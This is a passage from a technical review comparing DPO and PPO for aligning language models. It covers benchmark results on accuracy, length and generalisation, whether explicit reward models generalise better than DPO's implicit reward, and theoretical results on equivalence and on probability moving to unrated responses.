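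*CompassDPO* (2026) also trains on PKU-SafeRLHF and tests on four outside safety benchmarks. It attributes some of DPO's difficulty to conflicting updates, which can tie safe behaviour to patterns specific to the training set. Its method weakens those updates and had the lowest average rate of successful attacks among the DPO variants tested. The experiments compare only versions of DPO, so they don't show whether PPO has the same weakness.

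### Accuracy and length

DPO gave more accurate but longer answers than PPO on ordinary instructions. Each cell below gives the share of answers that succeeded on factuality, followed by the share that succeeded on conciseness, at a temperature of 0.1.

| Policy | AlpacaFarm (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Sequential (%) | TL;DR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.1 / 66.3 | 62.0 / 53.4 | 75.8 / 56.5 | 83.0 / 53.8 |
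| DPO | 77.9 / 49.0 | 63.4 / 31.7 | 82.7 / 31.1 | 82.8 / 54.1 |
| PPO | 76.2 / 64.2 | 58.9 / 58.4 | 74.5 / 58.7 | 83.2 / 54.3 |
| KTO | 78.3 / 43.0 | 65.8 / 37.8 | 83.9 / 44.0 | 82.9 / 54.4 |
| ORPO | 80.3 / 65.0 | 64.2 / 53.0 | 77.1 / 57.4 | 82.9 / 53.7 |
| Best-of-16 | 78.7 / 60.1 | 64.0 / 46.3 | 79.5 / 47.1 | 82.0 / 29.1 |

DPO scored higher than PPO on factuality, by 4.5 points on AlpacaEval and 8.2 points on Sequential Instructions. PPO scored slightly below the SFT model on both. Preference training similarly lowered OLMo's scores on cooking questions in Karouzos and colleagues' experiment.

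Some of DPO's lead may come from its tendency to write long answers. For instructions, Janiak and colleagues define factuality as both accuracy and completeness, and a longer answer has more room to be complete. KTO, which also tended to write long answers, had the highest factuality scores on both of these test sets. The study doesn't compare answers of equal length, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead is due to length.

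A table in the paper's appendix gives different scores for PPO at this temperature, with PPO more accurate than DPO on both sets of new instructions (65.7% and 84.2%) but much less concise than any other policy (17.1% and 18.0%). The paper's main results agree with the figures above, so these scores are probably a mistake. They may belong to an older PPO model from AlpacaFarm's creators, which Janiak and colleagues say strongly tends to give long answers. If so, this is another case where longer answers scored higher on factuality.

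DPO and KTO look successful on TL;DR if we judge by the generalisation gap. On conciseness, the gap between AlpacaFarm and TL;DR was −5.1 points for DPO and −11.4 for KTO, so both did better on the new task. The gap was 9.9 for PPO and 12.5 for the SFT model. Janiak and colleagues say that DPO and KTO did exceptionally well at summarising, given their low scores on the training domain.

But all five of these policies scored about 54% for conciseness on TL;DR. The gaps differ because DPO and KTO scored so badly on AlpacaFarm. Their tendency to write long answers to instructions didn't carry over to their summaries, which were about as concise as those of the other policies.

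The factuality gaps are even harder to interpret, because each is the difference between scores on two different measures. On AlpacaFarm, the judge compared each answer with a reference, while on TL;DR a small classifier checked each summary for claims that the post didn't support. The five policies' classifier scores were within half a point of each other.

The simplest explanation is that preference training on instructions hardly changed how the model summarised Reddit posts. Best-of-16 did change the summaries, and only 29.1% passed on conciseness, so the test could detect a difference. This low pass rate also suggests that the reward model favours long summaries, a preference that the PPO policy didn't learn.

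### Five preference datasets in 2024

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, repeated the comparison on five datasets. Using several datasets can show how much a result depends on the preference data, which a single pair of policies can't. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and trained the DPO policy and PPO's reward model on the same pairs. PPO used only the prompts from those pairs. Each dataset had at most 60,908 pairs.

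The policies were tested on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Most of these benchmarks differ from the training data much more than new prompts from the same source would. For example, a policy trained on chat preferences had to write programs that pass tests. The difference is less clear for policies trained on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset whose prompts were already diverse.

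PPO had a higher average than DPO on every dataset, and its mean lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant. The table gives the overall averages and the three categories with the largest differences, with DPO's score first in each cell.

| Preference data | Overall | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 56.8 | 45.1 | 91.8 | 56.6 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 / 57.3 | 42.4 / 46.4 | 92.0 / 92.6 | 56.2 / 54.2 |
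| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 / 55.9 | 45.9 / 46.4 | 67.3 / 79.4 | 58.5 / 55.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 / 57.9 | 44.2 / 45.9 | 93.4 / 92.8 | 60.0 / 58.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 / 58.7 | 39.0 / 45.6 | 93.3 / 92.6 | 68.1 / 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 / 62.2 | 45.9 / 47.7 | 91.9 / 91.8 | 69.3 / 71.5 |

PPO led by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. The two methods nearly tied on factual knowledge and instruction following. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) also favours PPO on coding and safety.

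Almost all of the safety lead came from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers chat with two models and vote for the better answer. Without this data, DPO would have led on safety by 0.2 points. Ivison and colleagues suggest that these volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. If so, DPO scored worse because it learned more from harmful preferences, which is not really a failure to generalise.

DPO's coding scores were low partly because training damaged a skill the model already had. Across the five datasets, DPO averaged 1.6 points below the SFT model on coding, while PPO averaged 1.3 points above it. The effect was largest with Nectar, where DPO lost 6.1 points on coding and gained 11.5 on truthfulness, while PPO gained 0.5 on coding and 3.5 on truthfulness.

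On Nectar, DPO changed the coding, safety and truthfulness scores more than PPO did, raising some and lowering others. On Chatbot Arena, DPO changed safety and truthfulness more, but not coding. The larger changes would make sense if DPO had moved the policy further from the SFT model. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence from that model could test this, and might reduce both PPO's advantage on coding and DPO's on truthfulness.

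PPO policies were also much more likely to work through mathematics and reasoning problems step by step, even when the prompt contained no example of doing so. Ivison and colleagues think this may explain PPO's lead on reasoning. A general habit like this could plausibly help on a new task, but most of the gain came from Nectar, where PPO led by 5.4 points.

On a newer base model, Llama 3 8B, PPO's average lead over DPO was similar (0.8 points) but came from different tasks. PPO led by 5.6 points on instruction following and only 0.3 on coding. A developer choosing a method for one task would therefore learn little from the average.

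### Mathematics and dialogue since 2025

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared DPO with SGRPO, a form of GRPO, using the same starting model and training problems for both. The models were Qwen 2.5 Instruct at several sizes, and the problems came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. DPO used pairs of the model's own answers, while SGRPO sampled four new answers to each problem.

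At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO solved 58.0% of new GSM8K problems and DPO solved 49.1%. The standard deviations across three seeds were about 0.6 points, so the difference is clear. However, this comparison only tests new prompts of a familiar kind.

The lead disappeared on less familiar problems. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, SGRPO scored 26.6% and DPO 26.5%. On three benchmarks of general reasoning, SGRPO averaged 59.5% and DPO 59.2%, compared with 59.3% before training. Neither method changed the general reasoning scores by a meaningful amount, so those benchmarks can't be used to judge which method transfers better. Li's conclusion that the choice of algorithm doesn't matter outside the training distribution is therefore too broad.

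This experiment is also weak evidence about learned reward models. Li does not describe one, and the reward probably came from checking the final answers, which is easy to automate for GSM8K. An exact reward could give SGRPO an advantage that PPO would not have when learning from human preferences.

The results may also depend on model size. DPO scored 5 points below supervised fine-tuning at 1.5 billion parameters and 7 points above it at 7 billion. Li did not run SGRPO at 7 billion, so its lead over DPO might not hold there.

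*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms on TL;DR and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogue data. All started from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for each task and had equal budgets for tuning three hyperparameters. DPO and GRPO were among the best methods and ranked above PPO.

This is some evidence that PPO is hard to tune even with a fair budget, but it doesn't show that fixed preference pairs are enough, because the study used an online version of DPO that collected new preferences during training. The test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so the ranking isn't evidence of how the methods would compare in a new domain.

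The dialogue test could detect only large differences. A bigger Gemma model compared each policy's answers to 200 prompts with those of the SFT model, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that this judge was right 70% of the time. If its errors were equally likely in both directions, a true win rate of $w$ would be measured as $0.3 + 0.4w$, so a true gap of 10 points between two policies would shrink to 4. With 200 prompts, the standard error of the measured gap is about 5 points, so the true gap would have to be roughly 25 points for the measured gap to reach two standard errors.

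## Whether a separate reward model generalises better than DPO's implicit one

The reward, the sampling and the optimiser all differ between the two methods, so comparing finished policies can't show which of them caused a difference in performance. A narrower test compares how well a separate reward model's score and a DPO policy's implicit reward predict preferences on new data. The separate reward model is usually more accurate by a few points, although one study found the reverse on mathematics and code. Researchers disagree about the cause, and a more accurate reward doesn't guarantee a better policy.

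### Accuracy on unfamiliar preference pairs

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained reward models and DPO policies on the same preference pairs. They then counted how often each scored the preferred response higher on new pairs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

They trained on one of three datasets: votes from Chatbot Arena, human choices between assistant replies in HH-RLHF, or GPT-4's choices in UltraFeedback. The test pairs came from the same dataset and from five others, which were the other two training datasets, the TL;DR summary comparisons, chat responses from Nectar, and answers to "Explain Like I'm Five" questions from WebGPT. The figures below are averages over three seeds, with the implicit reward first.

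| Base model | Training pairs | Accuracy on the same dataset (%) | Accuracy on the other five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 74.6 / 75.3 | 59.2 / 62.2 |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 / 70.8 | 59.7 / 64.1 |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 / 77.5 | 62.0 / 65.6 |
| Gemma 7B | Arena | 81.2 / 79.1 | 64.3 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 / 71.7 | 66.3 / 68.3 |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 / 82.5 | 67.7 / 69.0 |
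| Mistral 7B | Arena | 81.1 / 78.8 | 62.6 / 64.6 |
| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 / 72.3 | 63.2 / 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 / 81.6 | 66.4 / 69.2 |

The separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward both averaged about 77% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on. On the other datasets, the separate reward model was more accurate in all nine comparisons, by 2.8 points on average. Lin and colleagues also ran two more controlled tests. Across all five settings with a distribution shift, they found that the implicit reward's accuracy fell short by 3% on average and 7% at most.

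Validation accuracy would have been a poor guide to which reward model generalises better. With Gemma 7B trained on HH-RLHF, DPO's implicit reward model was 3.6 points more accurate than the separate one on data similar to its training data, but 2.0 points less accurate on other data.

The reward models dropped 10 points on new datasets and DPO's implicit rewards dropped 13, so the change of dataset mattered far more than the choice of reward. Switching from DPO's reward to a separate one therefore recovers only a small part of the loss.

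For Gemma 2B, the implicit reward was more accurate than the separate reward model in 4 of the 15 combinations of training set and new test set. For example, after training on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward scored 56.5% on the TL;DR comparisons and the separate model scored 55.2%. The results for all 15 combinations imply that the separate model was 2.1 points more accurate on average, but the table above gives 3.7, so the exact size of its advantage is uncertain.

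### New prompts and new responses

Switching datasets changes both the prompts and the models that wrote the responses. Lin and colleagues ran the controlled tests on Gemma 2B to separate these two effects.

To test new prompts, they trained on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and tested on comparisons between summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same group of labellers had judged both. To test new responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write the answers, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. The reward model beat the implicit reward in both tests.

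The first test is the closest match to the Reddit-to-news experiments on policies. It found that the separate reward model did better, whereas in the 2023 experiment the DPO policy beat the PPO policy on news. If reward models judge news summaries better than DPO's implicit reward does, a PPO policy that does worse on news probably made poor use of its reward. This is only an inference, because the base models differ, but it fits the other signs that the 2023 PPO policy was weak.

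The test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of changing the prompts, because summaries of news articles also use different words from summaries of Reddit posts. The response test isolates the effect of changing the responses better, and is closer to how a reward model is used during PPO.

### Training a policy with each reward

Lin and colleagues then ran two versions of iterative DPO that differed only in which of the two rewards they used. Both started from a Gemma 2B policy already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt in a new set, and DPO training continued on pairs made up of the highest-reward and lowest-reward responses to each prompt.

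On AlpacaEval, the policy began with a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. After two rounds it reached 13.9% with the reward model and 11.1% with its own implicit reward. The reward model's greater accuracy therefore seems to lead to a better policy.

The evidence is modest, though. If we treat the 805 comparisons as independent wins and losses, the 2.7-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors. The true uncertainty may be smaller because both policies answered the same instructions, or larger because another training run could have given a different result.

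### Why accuracy at ranking pairs isn't enough

Accuracy counts every pair equally, but optimisation pushes a policy towards the responses that score highest. Suppose a reward model ranks 99 of 100 possible responses perfectly but puts the worst one at the top. It gets only 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, an accuracy of 98%, but a policy that maximises this reward with a weak KL penalty will produce the worst response almost every time.

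The size of the score differences matters too. Consider a policy that chooses between two responses with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, and gives the first a probability of $p$. Its expected reward is $p r_1 + (1-p) r_2$, and the slope of this with respect to the policy's log-odds is

$$p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2)$$

If a reward model gives different responses nearly equal rewards, the training objective is nearly flat and reinforcement learning makes slow progress. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair identically and still train policies at different speeds. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured the differences in reward between responses after putting every model's scores on a common scale. The differences were larger for explicit reward models than for implicit ones in all the paper's tests, an advantage that accuracy doesn't capture.

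When people use a DPO policy, it writes a response one token at a time rather than ranking finished ones, and the response can go wrong in ways that no test pair covers. A very accurate reward model is also of little use to a developer whose PPO run fails.

### Does the implicit reward rely on particular words?

Razin and colleagues asked why the two rewards generalise differently, since developers can train both from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss. The only difference is how the network turns a response into a score.

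A language model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers, its hidden representation $h$. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. The reward model computes its score from the representation of the whole response, as $u \cdot h(x,y)$, where training adjusts the vector $u$. If we hold the representations fixed, one training step on a pair changes the score of some new response $\bar{y}$ to a prompt $\bar{x}$ by

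$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \eta\, g\; h(\bar{x},\bar{y}) \cdot \big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive weight that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The new response gains if its representation is closer to the winner's than to the loser's, whatever words it uses.

The implicit reward behaves differently, and the simplest case is a response of one token. The language model has a vector $U_v$ for each token $v$ in its vocabulary, and gives $v$ a probability proportional to $\exp(U_v \cdot h(x))$. The DPO loss depends on

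$$\log \pi(y_w|x) - \log \pi(y_l|x) = (U_{y_w} - U_{y_l}) \cdot h(x)$$

so a training step changes only the vectors of those two tokens. Suppose the training pairs always prefer "Yes" to "No", and the test pair is "Sure" against "Nope". Neither of the test tokens has moved, so their implicit rewards stay equal and the policy can only guess between them. A reward model can rank them correctly if "Sure" has a representation like that of "Yes".

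Razin and colleagues prove this in a theorem that assumes fixed representations, one-token responses, training pairs that both rewards can fit perfectly, and test tokens that never occur in training. Ordinary DPO training updates the whole network, uses long responses, and doesn't reliably meet the perfect-fit assumption. A large preference dataset also contains most common words, so many test tokens will have occurred in training. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the failure, which the theorem shows is possible, happens in practice.

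Another problem with longer responses is that raising the reward of one can lower the reward of a paraphrase. The probabilities of all possible next words sum to 1, so making one word more likely takes probability from its alternatives, which often include its synonyms.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues found an extreme example of this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained four small language models to prefer agreement, updating all the parameters. The reward models and DPO's implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward models were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

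The training data had only eight distinct responses, so a model could easily memorise their wording. The next experiment was more realistic. It used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained either on UltraFeedback or on RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions. The models trained on UltraFeedback were tested on changed wording, using responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and on two new subjects, mathematics and code. For those trained on RewardMATH, the test of changed wording used another set of mathematics solutions, and the new subjects were general chat and code.

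| Training pairs | Test pairs | Implicit reward (%) | Reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 60.2 | 66.5 |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 51.5 | 98.8 |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 51.7 | 50.5 |

The rows for new wording fit the theory, especially after training on mathematics, where the implicit reward's accuracy fell almost to chance. The rows for new subjects do not fit it. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was 10 points more accurate than the reward model on mathematics and code. After training on mathematics, neither did much better than chance on other subjects.

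So the conclusion that separate reward models generalise better is too broad. Razin and colleagues say that other factors must also affect generalisation, but they don't explain why DPO's implicit reward model sometimes does better.

Their results also conflict with an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, even though Yong Lin worked on both. In that study, a Gemma 2B reward model trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0% on the reasoning section of RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, while the implicit reward scored 71.7%. When the training data came from Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward scored higher, at 73.6% to 62.0%. Either kind of reward seems able to lead on reasoning by 10 points or more, depending on the training data and the setup.

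The two studies' results also differ on familiar data. Lin and colleagues' implicit rewards got 75% to 82% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs right, while Razin and colleagues' averaged 64.6%. Part of Razin and colleagues' gap on familiar data may come from how their DPO models were trained. Lin and colleagues searched over learning rates, values of $\beta$ and numbers of passes through the data to choose their DPO configuration.

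It isn't obvious which category the move from Reddit to news belongs to. News summaries have new subjects and wording, but the task is the same. The best available evidence for this shift is Lin and colleagues' direct test, in which the reward model did better, but that was one experiment with one 2-billion-parameter model.

### When both methods must give the same policy

Token-level cues are one possible explanation. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why a separate reward model should ever help. It learns from the same labels as DPO, so it can't contain more information about human preferences than those labels do. Samples from the policy don't add any information either if the same reward model labels them.

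They prove that, under idealised conditions, training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it gives the same result as training the policy directly on the preference pairs. The simplest version of the proof leaves out the reference model. Any policy $\pi$ defines a reward, $r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y|x)$, and the proof assumes that the reward model can represent every reward of this form and no others.

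Fitting the reward model then means searching the same set of functions, with the same loss, as fitting the policy directly. Both searches end at the same place, $\log \hat{\pi}(y|x)$. The reinforcement learning step next looks for the policy that maximises the expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's responses are. The solution gives each response a probability proportional to $\exp(r)$, and here

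$$\exp(\log \hat{\pi}(y|x)) = \hat{\pi}(y|x)$$

These probabilities already sum to 1, so reinforcement learning returns $\hat{\pi}$, the policy that direct training had found in one step.

The result holds for any number of preference pairs, however narrow their range, provided the two classes of functions match and both optimisations are exact. In a second version, which restores the reference model and the KL penalty, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the policy network can also represent the best solution.

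Language models satisfy these conditions only roughly. Developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same network, which gives them similar capacity, but their output layers differ, so they may not be able to express the same rewards. Training also stops well before an exact optimum. The theorem is most useful as a baseline, because if RLHF and DPO differ in practice, at least one of its assumptions must have failed.

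### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues think the important difference is how easily a network learns a reward model or a policy from limited data. The rule for judging a summary may be fairly simple, while the rule for writing a good one is complicated. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they have the capacity for complicated ones. If judging is simpler, training a reward model first finds a simple rule, and reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search all policies.

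A small example shows why the policy's task is more complicated. Suppose a summary of a court case earns a reward of 1 if it gives the date of the hearing and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The reward model only has to check for a date. The policy has to choose its first word before any date appears. For each opening, it needs to know how likely the reference model is to mention the date later. Shi and colleagues write the value of an opening as

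$$q(x, \text{opening}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

where the average is over the reference model's ways of finishing the summary. If summaries that open with "On" go on to give the date 90% of the time, and those that open with "The" do so 20% of the time, the averages inside the logarithm are 6.75 and 2.28. The best policy therefore makes "On" about three times as likely, relative to "The", as the reference model does. Nobody's preferences mention opening words, but DPO has to learn this anyway, and something similar for every later word.

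### Tests of the idea on Reddit summaries

Swamy and colleagues tested their hypothesis on TL;DR with Pythia models. They compared offline DPO with online DPO, so that a difference in optimiser would not affect the result. For online DPO, they used a learned reward model to select the best and worst of 25 fresh summaries per post. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the offline policy and was trained on the same human preference pairs.

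Online DPO beat offline DPO with GPT-4o as the judge. It also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human judgements. Poor tuning of the baseline probably doesn't explain the gain, since offline DPO was tuned at length and scored higher than it had for Rafailov and colleagues or Gao and colleagues. The experiments don't include PPO. They also change both the reward and the source of the training summaries, so a better reward may not account for the whole gain.

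Swamy and colleagues also compared the rewards alone, training an ordinary reward model, DPO's implicit reward, and a third version that sums token log-probabilities without a reference model. On held-out Reddit pairs, the ordinary reward model was the most accurate, followed by the version without a reference model and then DPO's implicit reward. Scoring token by token seems to reduce accuracy, and using a reference model seems to reduce it further. Razin and colleagues likewise found that dropping the reference model doesn't close the gap with an ordinary reward model.

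When each reward was used to pick the best of $N$ summaries, the rewards' ranking by win rate matched their ranking by accuracy as $N$ grew, both for summaries from the SFT model and for those from the DPO policy. This is better evidence than accuracy alone, although picking from a fixed batch exploits a reward's mistakes much less than PPO does.

If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should be enough. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as those the same size as the policy, and that larger ones brought no clear gain. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the amount of preference data might limit all the reward models before their size does.

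### Two attempts to remove the advantage

The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage should disappear for very short responses, because they need little planning and so learning to write them should be about as easy as learning to judge them. Swamy and colleagues had models write two-word summaries and used GPT-4o to supply the preferences. Online DPO then improved on the offline policy by at most about 1 percentage point.

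In another experiment, they made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that also takes word order into account. To judge perfectly, a reward model would need the reference summary for each post, and a policy that had the summary could simply copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement, while another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

Both results match the prediction, but other explanations fit too. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model doesn't have access to the reference summary of a new post, so it may have been inaccurate. An inaccurate reward model would produce no gain whether or not writing is harder than judging. Reporting the reward model's accuracy in each test alongside the win rates would help show which explanation is right.

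Swamy and colleagues also cut down the number of preference pairs, and online DPO from the SFT model stayed 10 to 12 points ahead of offline DPO. Their hypothesis implies that the gap should eventually close as pairs are added, because with enough of them DPO would learn the complicated function directly. They conclude that TL;DR is far too small for that. They may be right, but the gap would also have stayed constant in this experiment if more data never closed it.

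### Do the two explanations conflict?

Razin and colleagues argue against one version of the idea that judging is easier than writing, namely that the implicit reward is less accurate because a DPO policy must learn to produce good responses in order to recognise them.

A DPO policy's implicit reward can rank responses correctly even when the policy rarely writes a correct one. The implicit reward can put every correct response ahead of every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the policy's chance of writing a correct response rises over the reference model's by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is 148 when $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model gets a hard problem right once in a trillion attempts, the DPO policy's implicit reward could rank every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the policy would still solve the problem less than once in 6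 billion attempts.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia as the starting model, DPO's implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the separate reward model's 98.0%. But the same DPO policy wrote no correct routes, which clearly shows that ranking accuracy is a poor measure of what a policy can write.

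The proof doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues, because their claim is about how much data it takes to learn each function. The experiment is more difficult for them to explain, since the implicit reward was no less accurate than the separate reward model even though writing is much harder than judging in this task. They could reply that the training set was large enough to hide the difference.

The two accounts disagree more sharply about very short responses. Swamy and colleagues expect no advantage for a reward model when the response is a single token, while Razin and colleagues prove that in exactly that case the reward model has the advantage on unseen tokens. The two-word experiment doesn't decide between them, because summaries of new posts can reuse words from the training data. Repeating the experiment with test words that never appear in the preference pairs would be a better test.

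Both explanations could be right about different parts of the gap. Current evidence better supports reliance on wording as the explanation for failures on paraphrases, and the difficulty of learning token-by-token values is a plausible reason for the gap on ordinary Reddit summaries.

### When one network is too limited

In the analysis of limited networks described earlier, Shi and colleagues find that RLHF does better when only the policy is inadequate, and DPO does better when only the reward model is. They assume unlimited preference pairs drawn from the reference model, exact optimisation and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. They also measure success by true reward minus the KL penalty rather than by win rate.

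RLHF and DPO still perform equally well when neither the reward model nor the policy can represent the true reward, as long as both can express exactly the same set of rewards. In that case, online DPO sometimes beats both methods because it concentrates on responses the policy generates. If one network can express every reward the other can and more, RLHF does better in some examples and DPO in others.

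Fresh samples don't make up for a weak policy network in DPO, though. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which RLHF finds the best policy the network can represent and online DPO doesn't, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate the RLHF objective. DPO fails here because its loss trains the policy to predict preferences accurately everywhere, and a limited network may do that with a policy that gets less reward.

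Real projects rarely fit one of these cases exactly. A developer may pair a large policy with a small reward model to save memory, which would favour DPO in theory, or freeze most of the policy's weights, which would favour RLHF. But all language models are imperfect, and nobody can check whether a network could represent the ideal policy for human preferences.

Shi and colleagues also blame a weak reward model for PPO doing worse than DPO in the 2023 experiment on film reviews. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat PPO when PPO was trained on the true reward.

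### A generalisation bound for linear rewards

Most theoretical work on RLHF is about how well the reward model recovers the true reward. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes the true reward is known and studies how well a policy trained on $n$ prompts does on new prompts from the same distribution.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features of the prompt and response, $r(x,y) = \theta^* \cdot \phi(x,y)$, and that the policy has the matching form, with weights $\theta$. Under a condition on the training prompts, the trained policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training prompts, so quadrupling the prompts roughly halves the shortfall. This rate doesn't depend on $d$, but its constant factor depends on how evenly the training responses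 vary across the features.

The condition, called feature coverage, is the interesting part. The gradient of the training objective is

$$\nabla J_S(\theta) = V_S(\theta)\,(\theta^* - \theta)$$

where $V_S$ records how much each feature varies among the policy's responses to the training prompts. If a feature never varies, its part of the gradient is zero and the policy never learns its weight. The condition therefore requires the features that do vary in training to account for any possible prompt and response, up to an error that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$.

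If a policy trains on Reddit posts that never give it a reason to include a date, more posts of the same kind won't teach it how much dates matter in a news summary. The leftover error doesn't shrink, so the condition fails and the bound doesn't apply. The condition would fail for the same reason in any new domain that depends on features the training prompts never call for.

Even on familiar prompts, the assumptions differ greatly from practice, because RLHF normally has to learn its reward from noisy labels and a language model's internal features change during training. Li and colleagues checked their result in simulations with 24 and 32 features. For stochastic gradient training, which developers use, the guarantee reaches the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate only after about $n^4$ steps, or a trillion steps for 1,000 prompts. The paper proves no corresponding bound for DPO, so we can't use it to rank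 the two methods.

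## Responses that the preference pairs do not cover

The 64,832 preference pairs for TL;DR contain at most about 130,000 different summaries. A model with Llama 3's vocabulary could write about $10^{245}$ sequences of 48 tokens, so people have rated almost none of the summaries a policy might produce. DPO can reach a low loss while moving probability to these unrated responses, good or bad. PPO samples the responses that it makes more likely and scores them with a reward model, but those scores can be wrong, and experiments have found both failures.

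### Where the lost probability goes

In the earlier example of the DPO loss, $\beta$ was 0.1, and training raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 nats and lowered that of the rejected one by 3. Suppose training instead lowers them by 2 and 7 nats. The implicit rewards are then −0.2 and −0.7, so the margin is still 0.5 and the loss is still 0.47. But compared with the reference model, the chosen response is about a seventh as probable and the rejected one about a thousandth as probable.

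When training makes both responses in a pair less likely, other responses must become more likely, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1. The two responses alone can lose only a trivial amount. A 48-token summary whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a probability of about 4 in $10^{15}$. But one network computes the probabilities of all summaries, so an update that makes one summary less likely also changes the probabilities of many similar ones. Together, these summaries can lose a lot of probability, and the preference pairs don't determine which responses gain it.

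Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe training directly on preference pairs as a regression with far too few data points. Each pair constrains one difference between two responses, and there are vastly more possible responses than pairs. Many policies can therefore have the same loss, and some of them give a lot of probability to responses outside the data.

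They tested this on a small tree of sequences with three choices at each step and a single preference pair. They first trained a small network to imitate the preferred sequence, then applied DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the two sequences, and SLiC stops pushing them apart once the margin is large enough. Under all three methods, the rated sequences became less likely and some unrated ones gained substantial probability.

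### A policy that puts 90% on an unrated response

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* has a simpler example, with one prompt and three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0. The only preference pair says that the first response is better than the second. If the policy gives them probabilities $a$ and $b$, the reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss is

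$$\log\Big(1 + \big(\tfrac{b}{a}\big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

This falls to zero as $b$ goes to zero, however small $a$ is. A policy that gives the three responses 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore has the lowest possible loss, and so does one that always gives the preferred response. Collecting more labels on the same two responses wouldn't help. If 75% of people preferred the first response, the labels would fix the ratio of $a$ to $b$, but the third response could still take any share of the total probability.

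PPO can't end at the policy that gives the third response a probability of 0.9. Its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results, so a response with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability.

The paper proves that every policy PPO can reach from a best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach every policy that minimises this loss. The first part follows from substituting PPO's solution into the DPO loss. The second part depends on the reference model giving some response a probability of exactly zero, which a language model's output layer doesn't do.

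The difference disappears if the reference model gives every response some probability. PPO with perfect optimisation can then reach any policy that minimises the DPO loss, by the equivalence that Swamy and colleagues proved. The theorem therefore doesn't show that PPO is safer with a real language model.

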